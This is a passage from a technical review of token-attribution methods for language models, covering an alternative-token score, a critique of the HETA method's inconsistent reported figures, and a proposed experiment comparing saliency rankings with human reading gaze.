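$$A_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_v p(r \mid x_{i \to v})\; p(v \mid x_{-i})}$$

Here $r$ is the original response, $x_{i \to v}$ the prompt with token $i$ replaced by $v$, and $x_{-i}$ the prompt without token $i$. Suppose the prompt contains "prime minister", and the response has a probability of 0.4 with "minister" and 0.04 with any other word in its place. If "minister" has a 90% chance of following "prime" in this context, the sum is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.364. The score is then only 0.09, although changing the word would make the response ten times less likely.

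The score can also be negative, when the response would have been more likely with other words. One prompt labelled its text "Passage", and Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer. Part of the label had a negative score, and the alternatives pointed to "Sentence" as a replacement. Changing the label to "Sentence" made the answer more coherent. The experiments cover only seven prompts and eight models, none with more than about 1.7 billion parameters. Testing larger models would take a lot of compute, because the exact sum requires a run for every token in the vocabulary.

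This method gives predictable words low scores, and readers also tend to skip predictable words. The method might therefore agree with gaze better than other methods do, even if neither ranking shows which words matter for the task.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three signals:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(0.5\,S_i + 0.5\,I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the word's share of the attention-weighted flow towards the predicted token. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes near the word's embedding, and $I_i$ is the change in the predictions when the word is masked. The curvature term is meant to detect words that matter even though their gradient is almost zero. The paper's example is $\log(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$, but the slope there is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the curvature, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is even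 smaller. The masking term, which is a form of occlusion, would have to detect the word instead.

HETA's reported Soft-NC on a test of long-range word relations with Llama-3.1-70B is 9.9, far above 1.55 for ReAGent and −1.48 for attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. These numbers don't fit the formulas given earlier. Under those formulas, Soft-NC can't be negative, and because $H$ never exceeds 1, values near 10 require an $H_0$ of about 0.1, meaning that blanking the whole input hardly changes the prediction. The comparison also doesn't equalize the removal budgets.

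A second test in the paper, on texts that join part of a story to a science passage, has a similar problem. Its score is the share of credit on the passage minus the share on the story, so it can't exceed 1, but HETA's scores are between 4.25 and 5.10.

Yuan and colleagues included HETA among their baselines, holding the response fixed. HETA did better than attention rollout on five of six benchmarks when they removed image and text tokens in order of rank, but worse on five of six when they put tokens back in that order. These results show no sign of a lead as large as the one Pramanik and colleagues report, though the models and tasks were different.

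### A gaze test for a decoder-only model

These 2026 studies compare saliency methods with one another, not with human gaze. An experimenter could add gaze as follows:

1. Record at least a dozen people summarizing each of some 30 short news items about invented people and events, so that the model can't know the content from training.
2. Have the model summarize each item once, and keep this summary $y$ fixed from then on.
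3. As in Xu and Durrett's first stage, keep only the set $Q$ of summary tokens that need the source.
4. Make only source words eligible for removal. The instruction, the formatting markers and the summary stay in place.
5. Rank the source words by pooled fixation counts and by each saliency method, with the saliency scores explaining the total log probability of the tokens in $Q$.
6. Remove the same number of words by each ranking, such as 2%, 5% and 10% of the source, and do the same with random words matched for length, frequency, word class and position.
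7. For each set of removed words $r$, compute the average loss

$$D(r) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t \in Q}\big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x \setminus r,\, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $x$ is the full prompt and $x \setminus r$ the prompt without those words. The same rankings can then go through soft removal with equal values of $\pi$. Sentences with a single invented name, as in the earlier proposal for BART, would show which way of removing words disturbs the model least.

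A per-step version needs forced decoding with the human summaries. At each step, the experimenter would score the model's most likely token given the full source. The gaze list would contain only the words the writer fixated while typing or shortly before, and the other lists would have the same length. If the writer fixated no source words, the experimenter would skip the step.

The test should also include saliency scores from a second language model, since these, like gaze, come from outside the tested model. If removing the words the second model ranks highest hurt performance about as much as removing those the tested model ranks highest, and removing the words people look at most hurt it much less, that would be good evidence that the tested model relies on different words than people look at.
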